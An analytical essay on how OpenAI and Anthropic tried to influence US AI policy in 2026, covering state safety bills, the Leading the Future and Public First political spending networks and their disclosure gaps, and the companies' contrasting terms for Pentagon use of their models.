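In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. The company faced more than a dozen private lawsuits, so it had an obvious interest in such a law. It had told the public for three years that powerful AI needed oversight, but the bill would have removed one of the few existing ways to hold developers responsible. The usual argument for a shield is that unlimited liability discourages useful products and that a developer can't foresee every misuse.

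According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's policy work with Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May. They also complained about the company's links to a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Within weeks of employees criticizing the bill, OpenAI had dropped its support for it and endorsed a much stronger one, the audit bill SB 315.

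OpenAI also suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for federal law, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". This is better evidence of support for regulation than its letter on SB 1047, because outsiders can read the three laws and check whether OpenAI later lobbies Congress for something weaker. OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack also counts in its favour.

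The reversal doesn't show which position OpenAI preferred. Staff pressure may have persuaded its leaders that the liability shield was wrong, or only that it was too embarrassing to defend. Endorsing SB 315 also helped the company pursue the single national standard it has long wanted, since similar laws in three large states give Congress a model to copy. Either way, employees who had read the bill changed what the company did within a few weeks. OpenAI needs those employees more than it needs a state senator's goodwill, so their pressure had an effect that Wiener's public criticism did not have in 2024.

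### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for similar federal rules, and their differences showed mainly in the states. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that they endorsed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports of the results, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply for civil penalties. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions.

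Both companies therefore pass the test of naming a text they support, but the test establishes little on its own, because a company can nearly always find a text it likes when several are available. OpenAI stood to avoid two rounds of outside testing a year, possible delays to its releases, and lawsuits by the attorney general. Anthropic would have faced the same burdens, but so would its competitors. Anthropic also sells itself to businesses as the careful option, and published test results might have helped it do so.

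OpenAI could reasonably object that testing every six months doesn't suit an industry that releases models every few weeks, or that fifty states should not each run their own testing regime. Its support for audits in Illinois is also evidence against the claim that it rejects all outside scrutiny. If it wanted similar audits in Massachusetts, it could have drafted an amendment adding them to the version it endorsed, which would be better evidence of its intentions than either endorsement.

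### Influence that leaves no record

Companies also influence regulation in less visible ways than letters and endorsements. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry shapes US rules and whether it could capture them. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. They most often named six channels of industry influence.

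| Channel | Experts who named it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials consider | 15 | Speeches and testimony, but not private conversations |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Quarterly reports, with the gaps described above |
| Academic capture, for instance by funding research | 10 | Often a funding note in the published paper |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 | Almost none |
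| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious people | 7 | None |
| Media capture | 7 | Published articles, but not the briefings behind them |

The third column is based on what each channel involves and what US law requires companies to disclose, not on the interviews. Lobbying reports therefore mostly miss the channel that experts named most often. If an executive persuades a senator over dinner that the real danger is China, and the senator never drafts a bill on testing, the company has no bill to oppose and no reason to send a letter. However, the interviews measure what 17 informed people believed and cannot establish how often such persuasion works.

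Public comments to federal agencies are easier to study, because the agencies publish most of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but they counted citations and did not test whose advice the agencies followed. Earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

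## OpenAI and the Leading the Future super PAC

Election spending in the United States leaves a better, though incomplete, public record than private conversations with officials do. The AI industry's largest election network, Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave it $25 million. On 1 June 2026 OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group, making claims about money and control. Outsiders can check the claims about money much more easily than those about control.

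### Which payments the public can see

A super PAC may accept unlimited donations, including from companies and unions, as Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. A 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit, may campaign on policy and give money to super PACs, but it generally does not have to name its donors publicly.

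A company that gives money directly to a super PAC appears as a donor in the super PAC's next report, but if it gives through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the report lists only the nonprofit.

| Step | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| A donor gives to a super PAC | The donor's name, the date and the amount |
| A super PAC gives to an affiliated super PAC | The amount, in both groups' reports |
| A donor gives to a 501(c)(4) | Usually nothing, unless the donor announces it |
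| A 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC | The nonprofit's name, but not its donors' names |
| A super PAC pays a company for advertising | The company's name, but often not its subcontractors' names |
| An executive advises any of these groups | Nothing |

### The group's backers and aims

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025 and went public later that month, promising to spend $100 million. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that it planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the AI industry back. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily against critics of cryptocurrency in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist who also worked for Fairshake, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant.

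Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It says it opposes only policies that would stifle innovation, not all regulation. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected in 2025. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the group succeeded, whether or not it paid for any of the work.

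Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for 2025, lists $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, gave another $25 million in February 2026, bringing the total from these donors to $75.1 million.

The widely reported total of $125 million appears to count Andreessen Horowitz's money twice. Koltai's account and an FEC complaint by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) both give this figure. The filing lists the firm's $25 million and then attributes half of it to each founder, so the same money appears under three names. The complaint adds $50 million from the firm to $50 million from its founders, but the firm and its founders gave $50 million in total.

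In spring 2026 the group announced an even larger total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the main super PAC's receipts at $75.5 million by the end of March. Its affiliated super PACs had raised only a few million dollars from other donors, which leaves roughly $60 million unexplained. Some of that may have been pledges, and some may have gone to the network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

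Build American AI's 2025 campaign spending is another sign that it had donors the public can't identify. Transformer reported that Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign that year for federal preemption of state AI laws. But Leading the Future gave Build American AI only $500,000 in 2025 and sent nearly all the rest of its spending to two affiliated super PACs in mid-December. If the campaign did cost $10 million that year, someone other than Leading the Future paid for almost all of it.

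### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) after its staff had complained about Leading the Future for weeks. The company said it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and promised to be open about it if that changed. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the super PAC or "have visibility into their operations". It added that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and said advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as grassroots support.

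The claim about donations to super PACs is well supported. The donors named above account for all $75.1 million that Leading the Future raised, and OpenAI is not among them. OpenAI also risked its credibility by making the claim, because a single entry in an FEC report could have disproved it.

But that claim did not cover donations to a 501(c)(4). On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which in turn funded his group.

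A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that the super PAC or any affiliate, including the 501(c)(4), had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions. OpenAI denied that the company or the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI.

Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI". That fits the filings and would explain his messages without anyone having lied. But it would also mean that somebody inside the network regarded the president's personal donation as the company's, which is the confusion OpenAI wanted to prevent. The Brockmans' money probably reached Build American AI too, at least indirectly. They had supplied half of Leading the Future's funds when it gave the nonprofit $500,000 that October, so about $250,000 was theirs on a proportional count. OpenAI's denial is still accurate if "donated" means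 giving directly.

The involvement of Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, weakens the company's claims about control. Transformer reported that he was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe that he chose Vlasto as one of the group's leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI's statement mentioned none of this. A spokesperson later said that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but had no current involvement.

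The statement that OpenAI "does not direct" the group is in the present tense, so it could be true even if Lehane helped to design the group and choose its leader, then left it alone. He may not need to direct it if the people he helped to choose share his aims. The denial of any involvement with Build American AI is harder to reconcile with Transformer's account, unless Lehane was advising as a private citizen. He told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

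Leading the Future and Build American AI softened their positions on state laws soon after OpenAI did so in Illinois. OpenAI may have influenced them, or the groups may just have noticed that the laws had passed.

OpenAI's declaration that no outside group speaks for it differs from the other claims because making it helped to make it true. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress. This would make it harder for a lobbyist for light regulation to imply that OpenAI agreed, so the disavowal protected the company's name and also deprived Leading the Future of some implied support.

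### Anonymous accounts and hidden vendors

Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed them as sock puppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be unconnected members of the public. It is not clear who ordered the vendor's work. Lorenz had earlier found a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid influencers to spread messages against China. The agency that ran that campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto.

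OpenAI's post had not accused anyone by name, although Jain read it as a criticism of Leading the Future's tactics. Lehane told a reporter that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". The company gave up fairly little by objecting, since it had no donation to withdraw and would still benefit from any lighter rules that the tactics helped to win. But a company with no control over the group could do little more than object in public.

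The network's super PACs also make it hard to find out who does their work. By late April 2026, the Republican affiliate, American Mission, had directed about 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and the Democratic affiliate, Think Big, had directed about 97% to Lantern Production Consultants. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website and no apparent clients outside the network. By late October 2026, the network had sent more than $30 million through these companies, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

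The complaint concerns who received this money. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee can report a payment to its main vendor without listing subcontractors if the committee and vendor are separate and negotiate at arm's length, and the vendor expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the Delaware companies fail these conditions and that the super PACs must name the firms that made the advertisements. It cites the 1996 Senate candidate Woody Jenkins, who paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to keep the company's name out of his reports because it had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

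Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and there is a precedent in its favor. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee must name the final recipient only when the intermediary is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center considers that view mistaken and has challenged the dismissal in court. The FEC has not resolved the new complaint and, according to the Intercept, lacked the quorum to act. The missing names matter because a list of vendors would help outsiders see whether a super PAC shares contractors with a candidate it must not coordinate with.

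### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more on a race in Manhattan than on any other. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Think Big bought advertisements against him, while groups that favour regulation supported him. Published totals for those groups' spending differ by about $6 million.

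| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, June | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs that favour AI safety rules |
| Fearn, July | Over $19 million | About $8.2 million | All groups that favour safeguards |
| Sledge, October | About $13.1 million | About $8.2 million | The Public First network |
| Stan, November | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The Public First network |

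*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) cover every group on Bores's side, including Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers only Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, and puts their combined spending at $21.3 million. The table's $13.1 million is that total minus the $8.2 million that Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*, lists against Bores. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and the remaining difference of almost $2 million has no obvious explanation. All four agree closely on the spending against Bores.

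Rogelberg's headline overstates the companies' role in the contest. OpenAI gave nothing to the super PACs, and Anthropic says its donations to Public First's nonprofit cannot be used for election campaigns.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won with 39% of the vote. The result doesn't show that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. Bores's supporters outspent the super PAC by more than two to one, observers had expected Lasher to win, and Lasher had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

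Leading the Future wasted its money if it wanted a congressman who opposed regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that the group wanted to warn other politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Such a warning can work even if the candidate who wins instead holds the same views as the one targeted. By the time of the primary, OpenAI was recommending the RAISE Act as a model for federal law, yet a group that its president had funded was spending millions against one of the act's authors. Leading the Future then endorsed the act too.

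After New York, both networks spent much less. Sledge calculated that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the November races, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, and $5.2 million by Citation Needed's. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

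The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races over the cycle and had just over $20 million left. Many of its candidates won, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs owed their good records to races their candidates were always going to win. Most of the money they spent on competitive races backed candidates who lost. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which was a common view by then.

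### Brockman's donations and his employees'

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would donate $50 million in total, and in February 2026 it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff in June, ten days after the company's statement, that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the message became known only when the Times reported it on 30 September.

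Brockman's decision to withhold $25 million is hard to interpret, though it would seem to be much stronger evidence than a blog post. Changing his mind saved him money. The reason he gave was the trouble the group caused at OpenAI, not its aims, although he had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions. The group finished the election with $20 million unspent, so the missing donation probably did little to limit it. He told only the colleagues who had complained, which counts slightly in his favour, because a man interested only in his public reputation would have announced the decision in June.

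Brockman also represents OpenAI in public, so it is difficult to treat his politics as entirely private. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, that he was one of six technology executives who signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on behalf of their companies. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors. Leading the Future meanwhile opposed rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI. Someone could consistently support both, for instance if they believe that audits work best when they are voluntary. But an official in Washington who deals with Brockman about the agreement is unlikely to forget which candidates his money has supported.

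Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tougher safety rules that was set up partly to counter Leading the Future, Fearn reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. The alignment researchers Jason Wolfe and Julie Steele gave $5,000 each.

These donations are credible evidence of what the employees believe, because they spent their own money, under their own names, against the president of the company that employs them. They could also lose money if stricter rules reduced the value of any OpenAI shares they held. But their donations were tiny compared with Brockman's. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of what Leading the Future had raised.

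Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's employees felt free to oppose their leaders. OpenAI deserves some credit for that. It had said in June that staff could take part in politics in a personal capacity, which applies to Cerón Uribe as much as to Brockman. But a donation from Brockman is more likely to be mistaken for company policy than one from a research engineer.

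### Anthropic's donation to Public First Action

Anthropic donated more openly. On 12 February 2026 it announced a donation of $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it expected the group to promote, including transparency rules for frontier developers, tighter export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

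Anthropic said these policies were not for its own benefit, because they would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. They would bring more scrutiny, and Anthropic may well believe in all of them, but it would also gain from several. Transparency rules would burden its less open competitors more, as with SB 53, and export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals.

Public First Action raises the same problem as Build American AI because it does not have to name its donors. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the money came from other donors. Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor that spring. Anthropic demands "real transparency" from AI developers and could reasonably ask the same of a group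 it helps to fund.

In July Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a restriction its February announcement had not mentioned. That February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient, Public First Action, as a group backing congressional candidates. The description was fair, because Public First Action funds three super PACs. Koltai found that it had given them $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million, or $24.3 million in total.

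The restriction probably made little difference to how much the group could spend on elections. Other donors had given it over $60 million by the end of June, more than enough to cover the $24.3 million. Anthropic's donation could pay for public education that the group would otherwise have funded from other gifts, leaving more of those gifts for campaigns. The restriction would have mattered only if the group had wanted to spend more on elections than its other donors had given, or if those donors had set similar conditions.

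Anthropic's executives and staff also made political donations themselves. Dario Amodei donated $1 million to Public First PAC, one of the three super PACs, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That quarter, Public First PAC transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily on Bores.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
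|---|---|---|
| Organisation at the top | A super PAC | A 501(c)(4) |
| AI company's own money | None, according to OpenAI | $40 million from Anthropic, not for elections |
| Best-known executive donor | Greg Brockman, $25 million with his wife | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Donors the public can't identify | Build American AI's, apart from Leading the Future | Most of Public First Action's |

Leading the Future is in one way more transparent than Public First. Most of its known money entered through a super PAC, so anyone can see that it came from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. Public First's election money came largely through a nonprofit. But Anthropic announced its part in advance and explained what it wanted, while OpenAI did not mention Lehane's role until reporters asked about it.

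FEC reports can show that OpenAI gave Leading the Future nothing, but they can't show who advised the super PAC or why. The organizations involved could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing more. OpenAI could say what Lehane did in 2025 and whether it was part of his job. Build American AI could name its donors, which would settle what Leamer meant. Anthropic could publish the terms of its gifts and make any further donation conditional on Public First Action naming its other large donors.

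Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that disclosure would not be enough, because a few rich donors would still drown out everybody else. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of the same industry campaign even though they want different laws, but its point about the scale of donations applies to both networks.

In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, had an interest in that answer, even though it is an AI super PAC itself. But the networks' advertisements often don't mention AI. Koltai found that Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super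 PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit the audience. A viewer in Utah who noticed Think Big's name would have had to look up its donors, and then Leading the Future's, to find Brockman.

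## Anthropic's Pentagon refusal and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for government customers as well as for influence over elections. In February 2026, two weeks after announcing its first donation to Public First Action, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Trump administration cut Anthropic off the next day. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said it shared Anthropic's limits.

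### The ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

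In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its safety policy without the promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

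Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

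At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on 4 March.

The Pentagon reasonably worried about depending on a supplier with its own views on how to fight. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive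 had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

### Comparing the terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match Anthropic's limits. But the contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional terms on surveillance.

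| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's first published terms | OpenAI's terms from 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same |
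| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | The same |

A contract that permits all lawful uses excludes only what some other rule already forbids. Suppose an official legally buys the location records of a million Americans and asks a model to work out which of them attend protests. Anthropic's ban would rule this out whether or not it was legal. Under a contract that allowed all lawful purposes, the supplier could object only by showing that the request was illegal. The permitted uses would also expand whenever Congress or the Pentagon relaxed the rules.

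Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement were both partial. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic supported every lawful national security use except two. OpenAI's amendment created a similar exception by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data, an example Amodei had given four days earlier. This ban is arguably broader than Anthropic's because it covers all domestic surveillance, not only mass surveillance, but it applies only when the surveillance is "intentional" or "deliberate". Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover.

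OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen the limit. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not matter. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's reading, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing such weapons (25 January 2023) but not for the rules that require human control.

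OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. It said other labs had relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings confirm this for Anthropic, which could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model it had delivered. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, behind filters that it can update. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not allow. This restriction would rule out a drone that has lost its connection, but it may not rule out one that takes instructions from a data centre.

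### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei attacked the deal within hours, in a message to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious". OpenAI had not yet published any of the contract, so he was not judging the wording that later became public, though he knew what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic.

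The memo leaked on 4 March. Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was out of date, but he did not withdraw any specific claim about OpenAI. He also had a practical reason to apologise, because Michael had emailed him a draft contract on the morning of 4 March with the comment "I think we are very close here". The memo probably reflects what Amodei thought on the day he wrote it better than the apology does, because he was addressing his own staff, although he must have known that a message to the whole company could leak.

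### Two readings of OpenAI's conduct

The case against OpenAI starts with its timing. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI gave the Pentagon a replacement within hours, which made it easier to punish Anthropic, and OpenAI gained the classified work. It claimed the same two limits and told the public that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, yet it agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes. It announced the clause on purchased data only after customers started complaining.

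OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI risked little by making these requests, and the Pentagon applied the label anyway. But if the Pentagon had agreed to them, OpenAI would have had to share the classified work with its main rival, and a company interested only in replacing Anthropic would not have asked for that. Michael's email also makes OpenAI's account more plausible. He and Amodei were still exchanging drafts five days after the deadline, so the Pentagon may have been willing to accept written limits from a company that argued less publicly.

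The Decoder reported that Altman and his colleagues answered questions on X about the deal. According to Amodei, even OpenAI later described its announcement as confusing.

OpenAI took Anthropic's place and secured a real limit on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI get that limit by drawing attention to purchased data. OpenAI's claim to share Anthropic's limit on weapons is much harder to defend, because its contract leaves that limit largely to Pentagon policy. Outsiders can't judge how opportunistic OpenAI was without knowing when it began negotiating. The full contract might show whether OpenAI is allowed to block a lawful use that crosses one of its red lines.

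### What each company gained and lost

The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 0.5% of the company's annualised revenue of $19 billion in early March. The label could cost far more. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude, and a business partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label.

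Anthropic made the estimate of billions while asking a judge for help, and the judge suspended the measures in that case on 26 March. In April an appeals court considering the other version of the label called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained". Government agencies also continued to discuss using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. But the Pentagon kept moving away from Claude, and by September it was close to finishing, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

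Anthropic gained customers at the same time. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States for a while, and ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* That percentage can't be converted into lost users without the usual number of uninstalls. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 36% in about two weeks, but the refusal came roughly halfway through that period, and Goldman attributes much of the company's growth to its coding models. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion at the end of February. OpenAI did not disclose the Pentagon deal's value in its announcement, so outsiders can't compare its military revenue with its consumer losses.

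### The lawsuits

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. She struck down one label and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The law behind that label covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so.

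In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law at issue did not require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion.

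Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI has more control over its models than Anthropic had over a delivered copy of Claude, because it can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the models. On the majority's reading of the law, the Pentagon could perhaps treat OpenAI's safeguards as a supply chain risk too, which would make it harder for OpenAI to insist on its red lines.

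On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported later that month that seventeen former officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the second label remained in force.

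### Was the refusal a costly signal?

The refusal's strength as a costly signal depends on the losses Anthropic expected as of 26 February, not those it had suffered by the autumn. It knew about the threatened label and could hardly have counted on a surge in downloads. If it saw a one-in-four chance that the label would take full effect and cost $2 billion in revenue, its expected loss would be $500 million, five times the yearly value of its Pentagon agreement. An insincere company would have refused only if it expected to gain more than that from the publicity, or to lose more by giving in.

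The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits, because few companies would risk billions of dollars and a fight with the president to protect a brand. But Anthropic also had a lot to lose by giving in. It markets itself as the careful AI company, and many of its employees presumably joined for that reason. A cynical company with the same reputation might also have refused, especially if its lawyers expected to win in court.

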